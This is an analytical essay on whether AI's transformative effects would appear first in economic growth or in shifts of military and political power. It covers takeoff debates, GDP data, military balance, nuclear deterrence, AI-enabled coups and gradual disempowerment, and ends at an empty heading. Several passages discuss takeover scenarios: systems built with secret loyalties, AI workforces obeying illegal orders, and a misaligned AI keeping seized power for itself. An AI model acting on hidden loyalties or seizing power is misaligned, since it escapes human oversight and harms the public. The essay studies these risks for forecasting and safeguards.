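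### European expansion before 1700

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. In the long-run data he uses, world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. But by 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and coerced many coastal kingdoms that they didn't rule. In 1000 it was unclear whose culture and values would come to dominate the world. Kokotajlo thinks it was pretty clear by 1700, and that people outside Europe could do little to change it.

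A critic in the comments replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. World totals hide this, so he looked at individual countries, using population as a rough stand-in for output:

| Period | Yearly population growth, Britain | Yearly population growth, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first. But he used estimates in which world output growth reached 0.27% a year in the 1500s, dropped to 0.12%, and then rose to 0.40% by 1700. He also pointed out that rates around 0.14% had occurred in earlier centuries. On these figures, an observer could first have noticed a new and faster kind of growth in about 1700, when Europe's dominance was already settled.

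The critic answered that the significance of a growth rate depends on how long it lasts. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles an economy in 500 years. If that rate had held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the economy would have grown about 4,000-fold, whereas standard estimates are closer to 50-fold. Five centuries at that rate were therefore already unusual. Kokotajlo conceded that his imaginary observer was starting to look silly and that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence for a gap between growth and power than he had thought, but he didn't abandon the idea of a gap.

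The critic also translated the history into modern terms. In his example, US output doubles in 15 years (about 4.7% growth a year), roughly as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven (about 10.4% a year), with the world getting clearly strange during the second doubling. He said this wouldn't surprise him, and it wasn't clear that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. If power slipped away during those 22 years, a forecaster watching for unusual growth in the leading country might notice in time, but one waiting for 30% a year would not. So even the critic's version of the history counts against the stricter growth tests and suggests that a lower threshold would catch more.

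Two other things weaken the precedent. First, Europeans won control of the oceans with ships, guns and navigation, while the later boom came from steam and factories. The example shows that power can shift before a boom, but not that one technology causes first the shift and then the boom. Kokotajlo partly acknowledges this when he wonders whether computers and the internet correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine. Second, much of European expansion came later. Britain conquered most of India after 1750, and European states divided up most of Africa in the late 1800s, when their industrial lead was enormous.

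### Christiano's case that growth comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic data to provide plenty of warning. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which everybody would notice. He regarded output as a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages.

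Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which should bring nearly as much economic growth and military capability. Whoever gets the best system therefore enters a world that weaker systems have already changed, and faces rivals who are only a little behind. He and Yudkowsky went through this reasoning passage by passage in a 2021 exchange.

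The obvious counterexample is chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have never built spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily. He similarly argued that because present AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI will spread fast, there should be AI in between that spreads at an intermediate speed.

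He also argued from investors' incentives. Suppose a group can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum to train an AI that could only transform the world, because its owners would have made enormous profits in those six months. Attentive investors would not pass up that much money. In a later conversation that Kokotajlo reports, Christiano added that AI should greatly shorten product development, leaving time to deploy each generation before a much better one replaces it.

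Yudkowsky rejected nearly all of this. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone dies, with no economic boom first. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that law and bureaucracy cause much of the delay in deploying AI, and that these obstacles don't go away just because the technology improves. If it is illegal to build more houses, for instance, it will be illegal for AI to build them.

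The argument from money is probably Christiano's best, but it is about profits, which can be huge without moving world output much. A profit of $500 billion in six months would be more than any company has ever made in that time, but only about half a percent of a year's world output. The argument also depends on AI being for sale. A government that built the best system for its own use would have no customers and therefore no profits.

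Christiano's prediction is also hard to use in defense of a growth test, because it only compares the dates of a four-year doubling and a one-year doubling of output, and power could shift before either. Kokotajlo describes a world in which an expensive AI passes the point of no return while the economy is still ordinary. Cost and other bottlenecks then keep growth gradual, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's prediction would be correct, but too late to matter. Defending a growth test therefore requires the further claim that growth is a good barometer for power, which is the point in dispute.

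Neither Christiano nor Kokotajlo was certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI leaps ahead without a gradual build-up. Kokotajlo called his own view a strong opinion, lightly held. In a later review of his post, he stood by it and added that most of the risk from AI seemed to him to lie in cases where the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. He also said that Christiano remained unconvinced, and that he took Christiano's objection to the historical precedent seriously.

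### Power through slow diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, links growth to power for a different reason. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on other inventions for their benefits. In his account, a country overtakes its rivals by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than they do, even if it was invented elsewhere. Decades of faster growth then lead to military and political influence.

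Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that a general-purpose technology has broad military effects that arrive slowly, and that some of them come from higher productivity in civilian industry. The dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and armed forces were still finding new uses for it in the 1920s and 1930s, in radio, searchlights, submarine engines and the aiming of guns. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too small for it to keep up with Britain. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

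If AI works like electricity, Kokotajlo's view that power could shift quickly while growth stays slow looks wrong, because both effects would take a long time and a military can't get far ahead of the economy that supplies it. This is a serious objection to anyone who expects a single invention to decide who rules the world. It has less force against a political takeover inside a country that already has the industry. The comparison is also limited because electricity couldn't make plans of its own, as AI might. Ding and Dafoe contrast general-purpose technologies with narrower ones such as nuclear weapons, so their theory allows one particular use of AI to have a fast effect even while AI as a whole spreads slowly.

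In his book, Ding assumes that technology drove Britain's rise and examines how it helped the country become the leader in productivity. He said in a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book doesn't offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

Even if Ding is entirely right, a growth test could miss the kind of power shift he describes, because his theory depends on growth relative to a rival. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one grows at 4% a year for forty years while the other grows at 2%. The faster one ends up about 2.2 times as large as the other (1.04⁴⁰ / 1.02⁴⁰), which could easily reorder world politics. A test with a threshold of 20% or 30% growth would miss this, since neither country ever grew faster than 4%. A forecaster would have to compare countries as well as track the world total.

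### AI's measured effect so far

As of late 2026, AI has had a small effect on US economic growth, mostly by increasing spending on data centers and spending by people whose shares have risen. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

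Imports account for most of the difference. Buying a foreign chip adds to investment and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so it adds nothing to American output. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or roughly 0.3%. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. Furman judges that the stock market has mattered more than the buildout.

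These are changes in the level of GDP since mid-2024. Over roughly two years, a 0.3% increase adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 20% a year would need more than a hundred times as much.

Some estimates are much larger. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported an earlier calculation by Furman that US growth in early 2025 was almost zero without investment in data centers and information technology. This accounting shows where growth appeared, but not what people would have built or bought instead, and the AI investment boom seems to have displaced other activity. US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, but spending on home building fell. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*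 (2026) found that AI-related investment added about as much to growth in that quarter as AI-related imports subtracted.

Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because one country's imports are another's exports. The above-trend spending is around $440 billion a year, or about 0.4% of a world output of $100 trillion, leaving aside whatever it displaced. This spending goes on building things for AI, so it would count toward GDP even if the finished data centers stood idle.

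The effect of using AI should appear in productivity, but Furman calls the signs there "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on overall productivity so far. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, but Syverson points out in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) that the improvement began when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. The clearest gains are in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy overall (FRED Blog, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, 2026).

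Economic statistics may miss some of AI's effects. The US national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to estimate its impact indirectly (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives, which found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply, and that measured gains are smaller than the gains executives believe they have made.

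It would be a mistake to infer from all this that an economic boom must be far away. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as everything else. Suppose it begins at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2%:

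| Year | AI part's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 13% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 36% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 53% | 37.7% |

After three years of doubling, growth is still under 6%, and four years later it passes 30%. Nobody knows whether the AI part of the real economy will keep doubling like this, but the early years of such a boom would look much like the present.

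The small effect shows that AI has not yet met any growth test. It also suggests that the delay between useful AI and faster growth lasts at least a few years, which fits Kokotajlo's first sum. GDP doesn't measure the other delay, between useful AI and a shift in power. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Ding could all have expected a small effect at this stage, so it does little to settle their disagreement. Several years of growth at 10% or more without anyone gaining lasting control would support Christiano's view. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if one group used AI to help it take lasting control of a major state while growth was still 3%.

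## When is a shift in military balance large enough to count?

If AI shifts power before it speeds up growth, it may well do so through war or the threat of war. The military balance is the relative ability of states or groups to win or deter wars against one another. AI could change how armies fight, who would win, or whether great powers can deter each other. People often don't distinguish these changes, so they see any striking new use of AI in combat as a shift in the military balance.

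In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire transformed how infantry fought. Both alliances had them, so attacks failed on both sides and neither won because of them. Most analysts hadn't expected this, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, so the weapons didn't deter anyone.

### Targeting speed in the Iran war

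Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". AI can speed it up by sorting images and intercepted messages faster than analysts can. It can also let a force attack on a larger scale with the same number of people, because staff can handle more targets and each operator can fly more drones.

The United States used AI this way against Iran in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. One strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The number of targets hit reached 13,000 after a month, or a little over 400 a day after the first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also concludes that AI can speed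 up the kill chain, but warns that analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

This is a real change in how a war is fought, but there is much less evidence that it changed who would win. Nearly nine months after the war began, Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) found in June that the United States had achieved none of the president's stated goals. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, which this time had help from AI. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

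These verdicts are about war aims, which bombing alone often fails to achieve. They don't prove that Maven was useless, since nobody can rerun the campaign without it. The United States was already far stronger than Iran, so even a large improvement in American targeting might not have changed the expected winner. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the war provides almost no evidence about whether AI affects deterrence between great powers.

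### Offense, defense and investment

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It depends on the aim and the kind of conflict, so AI could make it easier to shut down a country's power grid without making it easier to capture its land.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made the idea precise in an academic paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They write A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests, and F(A, D) for the success the attacker can expect. This gives two measures of the balance:

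- **Ratio for success** is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker some chosen level of success. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 1/3. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier.
- **Success from a ratio** is how well the attacker can expect to do when the two investments stand in a fixed proportion, such as one to one.

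Either measure can change simply because both sides spend more. If two neighbors with small armies double them, this tends to help the attacker, who can push more soldiers through thinly guarded stretches of the border. If the armies are already large, doubling them helps the defender, because eventually no thinly guarded stretches are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. One of their examples is the Maginot Line, which France never extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, the defense might have done noticeably better.

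AI could scale up both drone swarms and the search for software flaws. In a program with ten flaws, for example, an attacker needs to find one that the defender has missed. If each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
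|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

The two sides have equally good tools in every row, but the attacker's prospects rise steeply and then collapse. A forecaster who saw AI tools help hackers one year couldn't assume that better tools would help them more the next.

Real software is messier, because new code brings new flaws and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the reassuring end of the curve depends on companies investing in defense. If a company spends nothing, an attacker who spends something has the advantage, however good the available tools are. Not every kind of weapon follows this pattern, either. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defense against drone swarms may follow it, but that missile defense probably doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that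 offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

A shift toward offense may not always make things worse. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is very strong, because they can keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offense is very strong, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. This is only a model, and people conquered in a short, small war may not consider themselves better off. But it suggests that a threshold such as "AI favors the attacker" would be a poor one.

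*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the incentive to attack, the damage an attack does, and the difficulty of attacking. A forecaster would have to pick one. Death counts would be a poor substitute, as *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues in a debate over whether steady death rates from conflict mean a steady balance. A country that knows it would lose may give in without a fight, so the balance can change enormously without any deaths.

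### The cryptography finding

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both have moved up their switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

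Codebreaking has affected the outcome of wars before. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that radio intelligence was the single most important factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. British codebreakers also read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. A state that discovered mathematical weaknesses in its rivals' encryption and kept them secret might be able to read some of their communications until they switched to stronger encryption.

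The finding is therefore evidence that AI could change who would win, but not that it has, since the companies went to the US government and publicly urged everyone to switch. Any advantage would be temporary. Two companies made these discoveries separately within months of each other, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". How long an advantage lasted would depend mostly on how long everyone else took to replace their systems, and an army with old equipment could take quite a long time.

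The finding also doesn't fit the model with ten flaws well. A software company can often fix a faulty program with an update, but replacing a widely used form of encryption means changing a vast number of systems, so the attacker can benefit long after the defender learns of the problem.

### Could AI undermine nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI let one great power find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would lose its main protection against coercion or conquest. Dafoe warns that an extreme advantage from striking first could tempt a great power into preventive war. Expecting such an advantage to emerge could also lead to war, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to attack this year. AI might also make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.

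Disarming a nuclear power is very hard, because even one surviving weapon could destroy the center of a capital city. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and its enemy has the same chance of destroying each one, independently. If that chance is 90%, about ten weapons survive on average. At 99%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 99.9%, the chance is almost 10%.

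This result depends largely on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If AI made the oceans transparent, it would expose every submarine at once, and an attack that cut a government off from its own missiles might disable all of them together. Shared weaknesses like these threaten deterrence much more than small improvements in tracking individual launchers do.

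Experts disagree about how close any state is to being able to carry out a strike that disarms a nuclear rival. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even very advanced AI would give a state enough confidence to attempt such a strike. The skeptics' case seems stronger for now, because defenders can build decoys, move launchers more often and add missiles, and AI can help with all of these. AI can also help detect submarines from faint signals, but only if those signals reach a sensor.

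Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, though, so it could weaken before the technology works. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned by Perry World House and the research organization RAND, covers the debate over whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Before AGI, a government might not know how capable its rival's AI is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises can show how officials might react to a suspected breakthrough, but not whether a real submarine fleet is still safe.

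### Nuclear weapons as a test case

Nuclear weapons are the best historical example of a technology that greatly affected power while barely affecting growth. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion over several years, less than 1% of the country's 1945 output of about $228 billion. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, or around 0.1% of world output.

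The world economy grew unusually fast after the Second World War, by almost 5% a year from 1950 to 1973. Economists mostly credit reconstruction, trade and the spread of existing technology. A forecaster watching growth would have noticed a change, but it would not have been the shift in military balance.

The apparent effect on war was large. Great powers fought each other in seven wars in the 92 years from 1853 to 1945: the Crimean War, the 1859 war in Italy, the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, and both world wars. The longest peace between great powers in the preceding century lasted 38 years, from Napoleon's defeat in 1815 to 1853. Great powers have not fought each other in the 73 years since American and Chinese troops stopped fighting in Korea in 1953.

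American alliances, trade and memories of the Second World War probably also helped keep the peace, and one long peace isn't enough evidence to separate their effects from that of nuclear weapons. The peace also came with a risk of a nuclear war worse than anything before it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, someone could reasonably have expected the nuclear revolution to end in catastrophe. So we can say that nuclear weapons profoundly changed relations between great powers, but it's much harder to say how much better or worse off the weapons left everyone on average.

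The changes also came at different times. In 1945 the bomb changed how wars could be fought and gave the United States an advantage that no rival could match until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Mutual deterrence took longer because each side needed weapons that could survive an attack, and the first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles didn't begin its patrols until 1960. If a shift counted only when one country had gained an advantage, the bomb would have qualified in 1947 but not in 1965, although its effect on world politics was arguably greater by then.

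### Do economic measures already capture military power?

If richer countries nearly always won wars, a forecaster could infer military power from economic data and wouldn't need a separate test. *The Power of Nations* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Beckley, examines whether they do. Beckley argues that total GDP exaggerates the strength of poor, populous countries because they use most of what they produce to feed, police and protect their own people. He proposes measuring power by multiplying GDP by GDP per person instead.

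Beckley's index multiplies GDP by GDP per person. A country with a billion people producing $2,000 each and a country with 50 million people producing $40,000 each both have a GDP of $2 trillion, but on Beckley's index the smaller, richer country is 20 times as strong. This helps explain how Britain could defeat China in the Opium Wars when China had the larger economy.

Beckley tested the index by checking how often the side with the higher score won wars and disputes involving great powers over about 200 years. That side won more often than the side with the higher GDP or the side that ranked higher on the standard composite index of national capability, which combines measures such as population, steel production and military spending. When he substituted his index into recent studies from leading journals, most of their models fit the data better. An earlier study by Beckley, which Ding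 and Dafoe cite, found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively in hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

Economic measures therefore already capture a good deal of military power, and Beckley's index suggests how AI could change it. If AI doubled output per person in one country, it would quadruple that country's score relative to a rival whose output stayed the same, but the balance would not change if output per person doubled in both.

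But the test covers only wars and disputes that happened, so it provides little evidence about wars that deterrence prevented. North Korea's index score is tiny, and building nuclear weapons did not raise it, yet those weapons made attacking North Korea far more dangerous. An AI system with a similar effect would not show up in economic data either.

Whether AI behaves like that depends on whether its military effects are broad or narrow. Ding and Dafoe call the broad kind a general-purpose military transformation, which took decades with electricity. They contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrower technology that appeared at about the same time and spread much faster. The US Navy acquired its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Even Russia came fairly close to Britain in submarines, because it could build them without a large electrical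 industry.

Organizations cause much of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, became decisive only in the Second World War. If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe admit that a single historical case can't establish this and that technologies may now spread faster. Still, their comparison makes Maven look more like the searchlights French forces used during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870 than a finished transformation. The searchlights were new and useful but did not prevent France's defeat.

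Economic measures work least well for narrow military capabilities, such as a way to locate submarines or break codes. Ding and Dafoe note that even the nuclear revolution didn't involve a substantial improvement in industry.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to achieve complete world domination. Even the strongest country can fall far short of this. From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs, but it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

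American restraint during the nuclear monopoly was partly a choice, and a more ruthless government might have used the monopoly to threaten other countries. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was huge, so it's doubtful that such threats would have given it control of the world. A lead in one technology may be short and may not be enough to give a country that much power.

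AI might provide a lead in several areas at once. Dafoe imagines a laboratory that expects, within 6 to 24 months, to reach superhuman ability in areas that might include cyber-operations, intelligence, strategy, persuasion and AI research. Weakness in one area could then matter less, because the same systems would be strong in several others. Jim Mitre of RAND presented a smaller version of this scenario to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He thought this could seriously disrupt the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace.

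Two of RAND's five AGI security problems are a sudden "wonder weapon" and a slower, systemic shift in national power. The other three are that AGI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent power, or make the world less stable. Only the first two directly concern one state gaining an advantage over others, and the systemic shift might look much like Ding and Dafoe's transformation. Someone could therefore agree with RAND that AGI is a grave security problem without expecting anybody to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

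Nuclear retaliation is also an obstacle to world domination. An actor seeking it would have to disarm several nuclear powers at once, protect itself from their weapons, or gain control without provoking them to fire, perhaps through persuasion or a takeover from within. Each additional rival makes the calculation with 100 weapons less favorable to the attacker. A purely military route to world domination therefore seems less likely than a large shift in power that stops short of it.

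### Possible thresholds

A usable test has to state how large a shift must be, how long it must last and who would judge it. These thresholds become more demanding from top to bottom:

| Change | Possible threshold | How to check it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wars are fought | AI selects most targets in most large wars | Strike records, military doctrine and official inquiries | Maven is an early example |
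| Who would win | AI lets a major power expect to beat a rival with three times its score on Beckley's index, for at least ten years | War outcomes against predictions from the index; repeated war games | The cryptography finding points to a possible route, but no such reversal has occurred |
| Whether great powers can deter each other | A nuclear-armed great power can't count on retaliating against a rival, for at least ten years | Changes in nuclear forces, declassified assessments and a panel of experts | No public evidence |
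| Decisive strategic advantage | One actor could defeat or disarm all others together | Rivals disarm or submit, or a panel finds that they could not resist | No public evidence |

The factor of three and the ten years are arbitrary, but a forecast needs specific thresholds, and these at least exclude a brief lead or a narrow upset. The test of who would win also requires evidence that AI caused the reversal, since countries have beaten richer enemies without AI. North Vietnam, for example, outlasted the United States mainly because it cared more about the result.

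A change in how wars are fought shouldn't count as transformative by itself. Armies have adopted radio, jet aircraft and satellites, and nobody considers each of these another industrial revolution. A lasting change in who would win a war, or in whether great powers can deter each other, would satisfy Dafoe's definition because it would be a radical change in power. Karnofsky's definition is stricter, and even an effect as large as that of nuclear weapons might not meet it, particularly for people who consider purely military effects narrow. A decisive strategic advantage would meet both definitions if its owner used it, because the owner could then reshape almost everything else.

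Secrecy makes it hard to judge on time whether the military balance has shifted. Governments hide their best capabilities, and if a country wins without a fight because of a new weapon, there is no battle to study. Britain kept its breaking of the German Enigma cipher secret until the 1970s, so a panel that met in 1950 to decide how much codebreaking had affected the Second World War would have missed one of the most important facts. A forecast about military balance should therefore let judges revise their answer later and record both the date the balance changed and the date they found out.

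## When is a concentration of political power large enough to count?

AI could change who rules a state without changing the military balance between states. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a rebellious general took Berlin with a few thousand troops, and the elected German government fled. The army would not fight the rebels. But millions of workers went on strike, most senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to hand over money. Kapp gave up after four days.

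### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and cannot rule if enough of them refuse to cooperate. AI that could do these people's work would weaken this limit, because a ruler would have to persuade or frighten far fewer people.

Suppose a plot needs 20 key people to go along with it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 do is 12% (0.9²⁰). If machines do the work of 17 of them, only three people still have to agree, and the chance rises to 73% (0.9³). Real officers watch one another and often join whichever side they expect to win, so their decisions aren't independent and the true figures could be very different. Copies of an AI model would behave even more alike than officers do. If a thousand guards ran on the same model, whoever decided how it responds to an illegal order would decide how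 all of them respond.

Money works in a similar way. A government with enough oil revenue can pay its soldiers without taxing its citizens much, so it has less reason to keep its citizens content. Income from AI could have the same effect. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the three most democratic countries in the world. The report comes from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which scores countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy.

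### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest argument that a few people could exploit this change. They worry about heads of government, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who are likely to command the most capable systems first. An organization might replace its staff with AI that obeys its leader even when the leader breaks the law. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into systems that others later rely on. Or a small group might have sole access to abilities that nobody else can match. They think a coup could then succeed even in an established democracy, where coups have been very rare.

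The proposed safeguards mostly try to restore the check provided by people who could refuse to cooperate. Developers and governments would agree on rules for using AI, and developers would train their systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several companies and branches of government would have access to the strongest systems, so that no single person could direct a whole AI workforce. Developers would also disclose more about what their systems can do.

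One objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly, as the US Navy did with radio, and generals may not want weapons that can act without them. Another is that rivals will have similar AI. Both are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind will happen soon, but the second holds only while the leading developers stay close in capability and don't work for the same ruler.

The plotters would also depend on the AI itself. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader pointed out that they would have to trust it to seize power with few people left to keep it in check. If the AI were misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers didn't intend, it could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter careful plotters, but not reckless ones.

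A harder problem with the safeguards is that somebody has to decide which orders an AI should refuse, possibly during a crisis when courts and ministers disagree about what the law requires. If a company decides, it gains some of the power it denies to the government.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody plotting to take it. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do. People earn less and make fewer of the economy's decisions, while AI produces more of what they read and watch. States that no longer need citizens' work or taxes have less reason to serve them, and officials increasingly let AI draft and apply the law. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent even if AI improves only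 gradually.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with some people still in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages very low, and governments could tax them. Davidson expects this to make a small number of owners very powerful. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

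A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* made a related point about shareholders, who often have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits. This is true today, but legal ownership can outlast real control. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, and the king has almost no say over how the government spends it. (Kings didn't lose their power quietly, though. Charles I fought a civil war over it and lost his head.)

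Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows them down. People who saw their influence disappearing would organize, and serious conflict could follow. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail, and suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it.

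That seems right about the early stages, when employers and governments still need people. Resistance may work less well later. Kapp's opponents could shut down Berlin by striking because the city couldn't run without them, but workers whom machines have already replaced wouldn't have that leverage.

A coup can usually be dated, but a gradual loss of influence might take thirty years without any single event a forecaster could point to. Either would be a concentration of power if control passed to far fewer people or to AI systems. A forecast that covers both needs a threshold that can be met without an announced takeover.

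### Facial recognition and protest in China

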